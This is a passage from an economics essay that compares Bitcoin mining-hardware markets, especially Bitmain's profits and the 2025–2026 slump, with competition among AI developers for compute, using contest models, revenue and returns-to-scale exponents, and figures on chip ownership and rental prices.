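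The argument is weaker when chips are scarce. The model assumes every maker can produce as many machines as customers want at a constant cost, so B is always ready to supply C. If B had no foundry capacity to spare, A's refusal would keep C out, and A would get its $444. Arnosti and Weinberg calculate that A could not earn more than that by selling to C at any price C would pay. So miners' equal access to machines depends on a second maker with a decent chip and the capacity to produce it. The same condition matters for AI developers that buy from Nvidia or Google.

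### Bitmain's profits in the first boom

Bitmain's accounts broadly fit the model. The company mined, but it earned far more from selling machines. Its own mining brought in $53 million in 2016, or 9.6% of mining revenue worldwide, and $199 million in 2017, or 6.2%. CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018) reports that hardware sales rose from 79% of Bitmain's revenue in 2015 to 94% in the first half of 2018. The company had cheap places to mine if it had wanted to keep more machines. In June 2018 it ran 11 mining farms in China, according to AVCJ's *PE-backed Chinese crypto player set for Hong Kong IPO*.

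The table combines figures from CoinDesk, AVCJ, Ledger Insights and SiliconANGLE:

| | Revenue | Profit | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $137 million | $49 million | 35% |
| 2016 | $278 million | $114 million | 41% |
| 2017 | $2.52 billion | $953 million | 38% |
| First half of 2018 | $2.85 billion | $743 million or $952 million | 26% or 33% |

The two profit figures for 2018 come from different news reports, which probably used different definitions of profit.

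In the first half of 2018, Bitmain made about 35 cents of gross profit on every dollar of hardware it sold. A margin that large is hard to explain if makers compete only on price. If Bitmain's price equalled the second-best maker's cost, as in Arnosti and Weinberg's model, that maker's costs would have been about 54% higher than Bitmain's. Bitmain may have had that large a cost advantage over Canaan, its closest rival at the time. Or foundry capacity may have been so short during the boom that rivals couldn't have taken Bitmain's customers at any price.

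In the same six months, Bitmain paid other companies about $1.5 billion to fabricate, package and test its chips. That was roughly 56 cents for every dollar of hardware sales, although some of those chips may have gone into machines that Bitmain kept or hadn't yet sold.

The prospectus also allows a rough estimate of how much miners spent on machines. If $199 million was 6.2% of all mining revenue in 2017, miners earned about $3.2 billion in total. Bitmain's hardware sales that year were probably between $2.0 billion and $2.4 billion, assuming they made up 79% to 94% of its revenue. Bitmain had 74.5% of the market, which implies sales of $2.7 billion to $3.2 billion for all makers.

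Makers' sales in 2017 therefore came to at least four-fifths of what miners earned before paying for electricity. The estimate is probably somewhat high for Bitcoin, because the sales include machines for other cryptocurrencies. Still, miners evidently paid for some of these machines with savings or with money from investors who expected the boom to continue, rather than with that year's revenue.

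Bitmain was badly exposed to a downturn. In both 2017 and 2018 it wrote off about a quarter of a billion dollars on unsold machines and advance payments to suppliers, because it expected some machines to sell for less than they had cost to make. It also held $887 million in cryptocurrencies, more than twice what it held in ordinary cash, mostly because customers had used them to pay for machines. When Bitmain filed its prospectus, it was worth an estimated $14 billion and aimed to raise up to $3 billion. Six months later it let its application to list in Hong Kong lapse, as The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019) reports.

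### Why machine prices follow the bitcoin price

In the next boom, machine prices rose almost as much as the price of bitcoin. Komaromi and colleagues built a price index that adjusts for machines' efficiency and for mining difficulty, so it roughly tracks what miners paid for the capacity to mine one bitcoin. The average bitcoin price rose 4.3-fold, from $10,931 in 2020 to $46,959 in 2021, and the index rose 3.9-fold. Most of the gain from the higher bitcoin price therefore went to the makers and to anyone who already had machines to sell, rather than to miners who bought machines in 2021.

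According to Warren's notes, makers can charge such prices when capacity is very tight, because every maker sells out and the price rises to whatever miners will pay, which depends on the bitcoin price. If makers can produce as many machines as miners want, competition pushes the price down to cost. Warren considered unlimited supply unrealistic for 2022.

Between these extremes, prices may never settle. In one of Warren's examples, two makers can each produce 20 machines for $1 each. If both charge $3.11, they sell out and each makes a profit of $42.22. If one raises its price to $3.33, it sells only about 18 machines, but its profit rises to $42.55. The other then has a reason to raise its price too. But once both prices are higher, each maker has unsold machines and can gain by slightly undercutting the other, so prices fall again.

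Both quantities and prices fell after the 2021 boom. Komaromi and colleagues found that Chinese exports of mining hardware dropped sharply in 2022 and 2023, while China's total exports stayed high.

### The slump of 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, makers seemed to be heading for another boom. TheEnergyMag's *$30bn Opportunity for Bitcoin ASIC Makers* forecast that miners would spend $18.6 billion to add 300 EH/s to the network in two years, and another $10.8 billion to replace old machines. The network grew by almost that much within a year, from 778 to 1,048 EH/s by December 2025. But the forecast assumed that the additional machines would cost $62 per terahash per second, and by early 2026 even Bitmain's most efficient model cost about half that.

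Miners had less reason to buy machines because each unit of hashrate earned little. TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026) reports that although bitcoin briefly passed $125,000 in October 2025, the hashprice was below $40 by the end of the year, far below the forecast peak of $105. This was the first bull market in which buyers of mining machines had more bargaining power than sellers. Five makers had new machines with similar efficiency, and by year-end even Bitmain was cutting its prices.

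MicroBT had also caught up on efficiency. In December 2024 it introduced machines that used 15.5 J/TH, matching Bitmain's S21 Pro. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, the leader's margin on sales shrinks towards zero as the second-best maker's costs approach the leader's, even if the leader keeps most of the market. MicroBT's founder, Yang Zuoxing, said in July 2026 that gross margins on mining machines had plunged, according to 吴说 (2026), a Chinese cryptocurrency news service.

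Shareholders in the smaller makers lost nearly everything. According to *Value Destruction in Bitcoin Microchip Manufacturers* (2026), Canaan's shares fell from more than $36 in early 2021 to about 40 cents in June 2026, and those of Ebang, another Chinese maker, did similarly badly. Part of Canaan's decline came from issuing new shares, which quadrupled the total number. But the company's market value also fell by about 95%, from $5.5 billion to $280 million.

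This collapse came even though the bitcoin price was well above its 2021 average, at $78,307 according to a 2026 newsletter from Canaan. The company couldn't sell enough machines at a profit. Its revenue dropped from $196.3 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $62.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, when it lost $88.7 million. Unlike mining companies with large power sites, it couldn't easily switch to AI. It had tried to develop AI chips for small devices but gave up in June 2025.

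Bitmain and MicroBT are private, so it isn't clear how much better they did. At least for Canaan, being one of only three large makers didn't bring lasting profits.

### Makers that mine for themselves

The slump also led makers to mine with machines they would once have sold, according to TheEnergyMag's *Arms Race Flips*. They had to keep ordering chips from foundries, but miners weren't buying enough machines. Canaan raised its own hashrate from less than 5 EH/s in December 2024 to more than 8 EH/s in July 2025, while Bitdeer's rose from 8.9 to 22.5 EH/s.

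By September 2025, Bitdeer had built 34.2 EH/s of its SEALMINER A2 machines but had shipped only 18% of that, 6.1 EH/s, to outside customers (Harper, 2025, *Bitdeer mined 452 Bitcoin in September, up 20.5% from August*).

A maker with weak sales might mine with machines that it would sell if the price were better, as long as they earn enough to cover their electricity. Its motive differs from that of a maker that keeps its chips to shut rivals out. Its mining still hurts other miners, because the network's hashrate keeps growing even after they stop buying machines.

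Bitmain instead looked for new customers. It sold hashrate to Ruihe Data, a Hong Kong-listed financial technology company, but kept running the machines itself. Once Ruihe has received 105% of its initial payment, it can keep the machines, return them or upgrade them. Bitmain also has ties to the mining companies BitFuFu and Cango, which together had close to 100 EH/s in 2025, about a tenth of the network. That figure isn't the same as Bitmain's own share.

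Customers have also accused makers of mining with new models before shipping them. The temptation was greatest when difficulty was rising quickly and a machine's first few months were worth the most. Bitmain's reported share of mining revenue in 2017 was only 6.2%, but that doesn't rule this out, because a maker could do it with an even smaller share. If the network doubled in a year, and one maker supplied three-quarters of the new machines and ran each for a month before shipping, it would have only about 4% of the network's hashrate on average.

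New makers have tried to compete with Bitmain by securing a large customer in advance. The Cambridge report names Bitdeer, Auradine and Proto (the mining business of the payments company Block) as entrants with notable advance orders or backing from established miners. Bitdeer is its own largest customer, and the mining company MARA uses Auradine's Teraflux machines. A large customer can help cover the cost of a design before the maker has won over other buyers.

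Proto's experience shows the risk of relying on one buyer. In 2024 it agreed to supply Core Scientific with chips for about 15 EH/s of machines. Canaan's newsletter described progress since then as unclear, and Core Scientific now plans to stop mining.

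## Whether AI revenue is shared out like mining rewards

Under Bitcoin's rules, miners as a group receive the same number of coins however many machines chip makers sell, and each miner's share is proportional to its hashrate. No rule fixes AI developers' total revenue or divides it according to their computing power. Customers can spend as much on AI as they find worthwhile, and a developer with a better model can earn much more than a rival with the same number of chips. Total revenue affects how fast developers can grow as a group, but whether the largest grows faster than the others depends on how the revenue is divided among them.

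### How total revenue grows with compute

One formula covers both mining and AI:

total revenue = demand × (total compute)^b

Demand stands for everything else that affects revenue, such as how many companies have learned to use AI and how much useful work a chip can do with current software. The exponent b measures how strongly revenue responds when developers add compute and nothing else changes. In mining, b is 0. Whenever b is below 1, revenue per chip falls as developers add chips, even if total revenue rises. Doubling the total compute has these effects:

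| b | Total revenue | Revenue per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mining) | Unchanged | –50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | –29% |
| 0.8 | +74% | –13% |
| 1 | +100% | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | +130% | +15% |

For AI, b seems most likely to be below 1 at any given moment, because customers pay for the most valuable work first and extra chips go to less valuable work. Rising demand can offset the resulting fall in revenue per chip. If b is 0.5 and total compute triples in a year, demand has to rise by 73% to keep revenue per chip constant.

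So far, demand has risen fast enough to keep revenue per gigawatt from falling for at least one large developer. By Friar's figures, OpenAI earned about $10 billion a year per gigawatt in both 2023 and 2025, although its compute grew almost tenfold in between. If demand had stayed constant, b would have to be about 1 to explain this. But the models improved greatly in those two years, which must have raised demand, so b was probably lower.

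Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Total AI revenue evidently grew a great deal too, since otherwise other developers would have had to lose $15.6 billion a quarter, about three times OpenAI's quarterly revenue at the end of 2025.

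AI revenue may not keep growing at this pace. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) considers it possible that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation. If demand stalled across the industry, adding chips would mainly lower prices and shift customers between developers, which would make AI much more like mining.

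Revenue has grown even though the price of any given capability falls quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute that AI needs. Epoch AI found that the training compute required for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues started from the prices of open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimated a threefold improvement each year. Because that figure excludes savings from hardware, the prices themselves must have fallen faster.

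Lowering AI prices can increase revenue if customers buy enough more. Anthropic estimated in its share prospectus that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater usage and other changes must have added about $6 billion.

### The returns exponent

Suppose that each developer's share of revenue depends on its compute in this way:

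share of revenue = (developer's compute)^k ÷ sum of (each developer's compute)^k

The returns exponent, k, measures how much a developer gains from having more compute than its rivals. A developer with twice a rival's compute earns twice as much if k is 1, as in mining. It earns 2.8 times as much if k is 1.5, and 1.7 times as much if k is 0.8.

Suppose two developers have 60% and 40% of all compute, pay the same price for chips and spend the same fraction of revenue on them. Each developer's share of new chips then equals its share of revenue. If k is 1, the larger developer buys 60% of the new chips and its share of compute stays the same. It buys 64.8% if k is 1.5 and 58.0% if k is 0.8.

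The effect builds up over several rounds. If each round of purchases doubles the total compute and the old chips stay in use, the larger developer's new share is halfway between its old share and its share of purchases. Its share of compute changes as follows:

| Rounds of purchases | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 59.0% | 60% | 62.4% |
| 2 | 58.1% | 60% | 65.2% |
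| 3 | 57.3% | 60% | 68.6% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 60% | 76.8% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 60% | 95.4% |

The smaller developer might not notice at first that it is falling behind, because its own compute is growing fast. In the first round with k at 1.5, its compute grows by 88%, while the larger developer's grows by 108%.

Small departures from proportionality have little effect. With k at 1.1, ten rounds would raise the larger developer's share to only about 66%, by which time total compute would have grown a thousandfold. One developer can get far ahead of the other only if k stays well above 1 for years.

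Growth in AI revenue doesn't change the figures in the table, but it shortens the rounds, because developers can afford to double their compute sooner. If k is above 1, the leader therefore pulls away sooner when revenue grows fast.

### How many developers there is room for

In the table, developers spend a fixed fraction of their revenue. Arnosti and Weinberg, in the 2018 draft of their paper on mining, instead let each contestant choose the amount that earns it the most. With a fixed prize and k above 1, the best choice for every contestant that takes part is:

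spending = k × share × (1 – share) × prize

Its revenue is its share times the prize. Spending is therefore higher than revenue unless k × (1 – share) is at most 1, which means that the contestant's share has to be at least 1 – 1/k. Since the shares add up to 100%, the contest has room for at most k/(k – 1) contestants:

| k | Smallest share that avoids a loss | Most contestants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 21 |
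| 1.1 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |

Above 2, no set of fixed spending levels is stable, because each contestant would do best either to slightly outspend its largest rival or to drop out.

Arnosti and Weinberg were writing about mining, where large miners pay less per machine for power and cooling and are somewhat less likely to lose a block when two miners find one at almost the same time. Even these small advantages could limit the number of miners. In AI, a larger computer may also produce a better product, so k could be much further above 1.

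But the survivors may still earn little when k is high. If two equal contestants compete with k at 1, each spends a quarter of the prize, so together they keep half. With k at 1.5 they keep only a quarter, and with k at 2 they keep nothing. Extra compute takes more revenue from the rival when k is high, so both buy more of it. Two or three developers with thin profits would therefore be consistent with strong returns to size.

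The draft also shows that the most efficient company doesn't always win when k is above 1. With k at 1.5, three established contestants can keep out a newcomer whose costs are up to 24% lower than theirs. A newcomer that starts small would earn too little per unit of compute, and one that starts large would face three large rivals. In a proportional contest, the same newcomer could start small and make a profit.

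The exact limits hold only if the prize is fixed. If total revenue instead grew as the square root of total compute, the same reasoning would give a limit of two rather than three at k = 1.5 for contestants of equal size. Each contestant would buy more compute because its purchases would also increase total revenue.

### Why k might be well above 1

Model quality could make k higher. Suppose a developer's revenue is proportional to its compute times the quality of its model, and quality is proportional to the square root of compute. Revenue is then proportional to compute to the power of 1.5, so k is 1.5. If rivals copied enough of the leader's methods to halve the exponent on quality, k would fall to 1.25, and if they copied all of them, it would fall to 1.

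How AI revenue is shared also depends on what customers use the models for. For difficult work, such as finding a flaw in a large program, a model that nearly succeeds may be worth very little, so a small lead in quality can attract a large part of the spending. For routine work, such as summarising emails, customers have less reason to pay for the best model.

More compute can also improve later models through research. A developer that uses its own AI to write code, run experiments and design training methods gets more research done with more chips, and each improvement helps with the next. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic calls this "closing the loop", has made it its core business plan, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This implies that Anthropic thinks its rivals could close the loop too.

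AI already speeds up some of this work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to estimate how much. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual Anthropic researchers can do.

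The effect on the models themselves is less clear. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. AI also remains weak at some parts of research. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

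*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread that began in 2024) offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If both companies had compounding gains from AI research, their progress should keep accelerating, but each seems to have had a single jump. Anthropic may just have adopted the same kind of training later, in which case its acceleration came from imitation.

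### OpenAI's pretraining record

The most striking sign of faster progress comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from OpenAI's own code.

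Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They left out OpenAI's best internal model, which has an even lower loss.

Compounding research could produce such a change, but so could a backlog of unapplied research. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use the larger computers it had acquired. On this account, the rapid fall would end when the company had caught up. This explanation fits the timing well, since OpenAI's president described the model released around the start of the acceleration as the result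 of two years of research.

Measurement problems could also explain part of the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss depends on how a model splits text into pieces, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. But the post expresses doubt about the researcher Toby Ord's suggestion that the acceleration is an artefact.

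A lower loss doesn't translate directly into a more capable product. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards successful answers. Broader measures of capability haven't shown the sudden break seen in the loss figures. METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

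Even a real acceleration would be weak evidence about k, because the record covers one company over time, while k depends on how much better a larger developer does than a smaller one at the same moment. Two weeks later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed that Anthropic's loss has also been falling. If AI-assisted research accelerates all the leading developers by the same factor, their relative positions don't change. OpenAI's faster pretraining also didn't put it clearly in front. In November, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

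### How quickly rivals catch up

The lead in AI capabilities has changed hands several times. Epoch AI lists the models that have set a record on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. By the dates on that list, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for 16 days in spring 2025 before OpenAI's o3 beat it. Google retook the record with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18 and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. Those last two models scored 153 and 155, with overlapping margins of error, so Google may not have fallen behind.

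OpenAI held the record for most of that year, until it was overtaken by Anthropic, which had been a much smaller company. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $5.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while OpenAI ended the year above $20 billion. If k were high and revenue paid for all compute, OpenAI should have pulled further ahead. But investors' money helped Anthropic get chips that its own revenue couldn't have bought, so this case is a more direct test of the whole argument than of k. It does show that a developer with a small share of revenue can produce the best model.

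Prices show how quickly competitors can match the cheaper models. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the price changes of summer 2026. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, on June 26 at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 on July 30. OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task shows that Luna would have compared unfavorably with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at the old price.

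The other developers made similar moves in August, according to *多家美企密集宣布* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase, and OpenAI cut the price of another model by more than 20%. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026). By October, OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026).

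Prices for the best models held up for longer. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's larger model of June 2026, cost $30 per million output tokens, the same as its predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out a month later at $25. Luna's new price was less than a twentieth of either. Customers still paid far more for the most capable models than for those that competitors could match.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable chips can run them. Such open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Once they reach a capability, the market for it has something close to the free entry found in mining. A company can sell that capability without research staff, so competition should push the price towards the cost of hardware and electricity. A leading developer can charge a premium only for what open-weight models can't yet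 do.

k is harder to determine when customers can easily switch between models. They can move to a better model as soon as it comes out, which raises the reward for being slightly ahead and so raises k. But they can leave just as easily a few months later. High returns to quality therefore help one developer widen its lead only if the developer with the most compute also continues to have the best model.

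Developers might even agree to limits that would let rivals catch up. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on loss and other measures, that no developer would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A leader waiting at a limit would lose some of its advantage as others reached it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss to set limits. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's concerns, notes that developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, or use the wait to find better training methods. A leader might therefore stay ahead despite the limit.

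The evidence fits a k somewhat above 1 for the most difficult work and close to 1 for work that several models can do. Nobody has measured k, since that would require revenue and compute figures for several developers at the same time. The frequent changes of leader make a high and lasting k unlikely in 2025 and 2026, but k could still rise later if AI takes over the parts of research that it still does badly.

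### What developers keep

Profit margins might seem to offer a more direct test. Anthropic's prospectus gives the following figures:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million | –$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

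Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin is a better measure because it excludes those charges and pay in shares. Multiplying revenue by this margin gives an adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.6 billion in the third, so Anthropic kept only about 6 cents of each dollar of revenue it added between the two quarters.

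Miners' margins come under similar pressure when they expand, because their new machines reduce what their old ones earn. But Anthropic attributes the pressure on its own margin mainly to the cost of compute. It had to rent some of its capacity on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term agreements. It expects its margin to improve as it replaces this capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure. The $600 million in price cuts had a smaller effect, equal to 3.5% of the quarter's revenue.

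One would also expect a thin margin from a company that reinvests heavily. A miner that buys machines spreads their cost over several years, whereas a developer that rents chips to train its next model counts the rent as an expense immediately. Anthropic's 15% margin is therefore calculated after deducting much of its reinvestment. It could reflect fierce competition, or a business that earns plenty from its customers and spends it on research. Separate figures for the costs of serving customers and of research would help distinguish these explanations.

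In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra describe the leading AI developers as fierce competitors but identify economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. Training a model is expensive however many people use it, so a developer with more customers can spread the cost more widely, as Bitmain could with its chip designs. They also warn that one company could come to dominate the market. Fewer developers would probably mean higher margins and more income to reinvest.

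For now, the price cuts of 2026 support the comparison with mining. 凤凰网 observes that frontier models commanded high premiums only half a year earlier, but that the business had come to resemble a race to build infrastructure for an ordinary commodity. Anthropic would struggle in such a market for long, because Williams calculates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend on compute.

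### Whether a rising frontier works like rising difficulty

A model that never changes earns less as competitors improve, much as a mining machine earns less as difficulty rises. OpenAI had to cut Luna's price by 80% after five weeks to keep it competitive. Developers also have to keep spending just to hold their position. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay by the investor Sequoia Capital, makes this point about the cloud companies that build data centres. It argues that if there were only one AI company, it would build slowly and learn from its early sites, whereas Microsoft, Amazon and Google each feel compelled to match the others. The imaginary Bitcoin cartel that mined with three laptops could also take its time because it had no competitors.

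AI revenue differs from mining rewards in who loses when one competitor improves. When a miner's new machines raise the difficulty, its own old machines earn less, as do its rivals' machines. A developer that releases a better model gains revenue while its rivals' models lose value. The rivals recover only by catching up, which can take months, and meanwhile the leader can spend its extra income on the next model. A miner that expands gets no such head start, because it never earns more per guess than anyone else.

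Better AI also increases total revenue, since a more capable model can do work that customers could not buy before. A developer that falls behind may therefore lose market share and still earn more than the year before, which a miner can do only if the bitcoin price rises.

Progress also affects old hardware differently. A mining machine doesn't get better at guessing after it leaves the factory, so every improvement in newer machines makes it worth less. An AI chip can run next year's model, and a better training method can raise the value of every chip a developer already owns. Competition may pass most of that gain on to customers once the method spreads, but the chip doesn't become obsolete the way an ASIC does when a more efficient one comes out.

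Finally, difficulty falls when miners switch off their machines, which helps mining recover from a slump, but the standard set by the best AI models doesn't drop when a developer fails. The survivors would gain its customers but still have to compete with the best existing models, including any open-weight models the failed developer had published.

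## Whether one AI developer could buy most of the chips

A developer that earns more per chip than its rivals can pull away from them only if it finds enough chips for sale and outbids the other buyers. AI chips are much scarcer than mining machines, and some chip suppliers develop their own AI models.

### Who owns AI chips and who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the best-known models, own very few chips and rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share alone at about 25%, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5%.

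The ranking changes if one counts the chips that developers use. The table's estimates for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100 equivalents working at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
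|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five together used about 38% of the total. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds and advertising.

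OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable, because the company has published the power capacity of its data centres. DeepMind's range is so wide that it may have had more compute than OpenAI. The shares also depend on how soon chips start working after their makers sell them. The table uses a delay of three months. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million H100 equivalents were working, and OpenAI had about 15% of them.

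Anthropic has probably been catching up with OpenAI, the largest developer, since then. In 2025, its bill for rented compute was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. By the third quarter it was probably spending faster than its average for the year, which would make the gap wider than the difference between these figures. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has been growing threefold.

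### What it would take to reach half

Suppose a developer uses 15% of the world's AI chips and wants half of them within two years. If the world has 100 chips now and the total doubles each year, there will be 400 in two years, including 300 new ones. The developer needs 200 and already has 15, so it has to get 185 of the new chips, or about 62%. If nobody retires any chips, the general rule is:

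share of new chips needed = (target share × growth factor – share now) ÷ (growth factor – 1)

The growth factor here is four, because the total doubles twice. Other starting points and growth rates give these results:

| World total each year | Starting with 5% | Starting with 15% | Starting with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by half | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| Doubles | 65% | 62% | 57% |
| Triples | 56% | 54% | 53% |

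A developer's starting share of world compute matters little by itself when the total grows quickly, because new chips soon outnumber the old ones. World compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, to reach half of the total, a developer with 5% needs only a slightly larger share of the new chips than one with 30%. If growth slows, a head start matters more, but a developer also has to buy a much larger share of each year's supply to reach half.

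OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, faster than the 13-fold growth that the 15% example requires. But OpenAI started with so little compute that, on Epoch AI's figures, it needed only about a tenth of the chips sold in 2025 to grow that fast. To reach half, its share would have to be about six times as large.

Dylan Patel doesn't expect a single company to buy most of the chips. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together are getting about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will get 40% to 50% in 2027. If they split it equally and the world total triples each year, a developer that began 2026 with 11% of the world's compute would have about 14% at the end of that year and at most 21% at the end of 2027. The two companies could eventually control most of the world's compute together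 without either getting far ahead of the other.

### Why the biggest buyer raises its own costs

Chip makers can't quickly increase production when developers offer more money. In the short run, higher bids mostly decide who gets the existing supply. Suppose 100 megawatts of compute come up for rent, and five groups of users each want 20 megawatts. The most they would pay for a megawatt for a year is $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million respectively. A leading developer, which could earn $50 million from every megawatt, has to outbid one group after another, and everyone who rents pays the same price:

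| Developer's share | Price per megawatt | Developer's rent | Developer's revenue | Revenue minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12 million | $240 million | $1,000 million | $760 million |
| 40% | $15 million | $600 million | $2,000 million | $1,400 million |
| 60% | $20 million | $1,200 million | $3,000 million | $1,800 million |
| 80% | $30 million | $2,400 million | $4,000 million | $1,600 million |
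| 100% | $40 million | $4,000 million | $5,000 million | $1,000 million |

The developer makes the most profit with 60% of the compute, even though it can earn more from every megawatt than anyone else. Another 20 megawatts would earn it $1 billion but add $1.2 billion to its rent, because it would also pay $10 million more for each of the 60 megawatts it already had. Miners face a similar limit, since a large miner's new machines reduce what its old ones earn. In AI, the other users who keep their compute also pay higher rent, and the extra money goes to the owners of the chips.

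An average of $50 million is also generous. Dylan Patel says that the labs have used about 40% of their compute to serve customers and the rest to develop models. A developer that earns $50 million from each megawatt serving customers therefore averages $20 million per megawatt across all its compute. At that average, the developer in the example would do best with a 40% share of the supply. It might still rent more in the hope that research would raise its later revenue, but beyond a 60% share its rent would exceed its revenue.

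Compute prices have risen as the labs have grown. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. According to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, SpaceX rented compute to Anthropic and Google at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. His firm puts the price of large amounts of compute at short notice as high as $50 million per megawatt.

Even so, Dylan Patel expects most compute to cost less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027. Most builders can't borrow the money to build until a customer has signed a contract, so they agree on a price well in advance. SpaceX could build first and look for customers once compute was scarce.

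Long contracts also weaken the limit in the example. If the developer had already fixed the rent on its 60 megawatts at $20 million per megawatt, another 20 megawatts at $30 million per megawatt would cost $600 million and bring in $1 billion, so it would keep expanding.

### How much suppliers take

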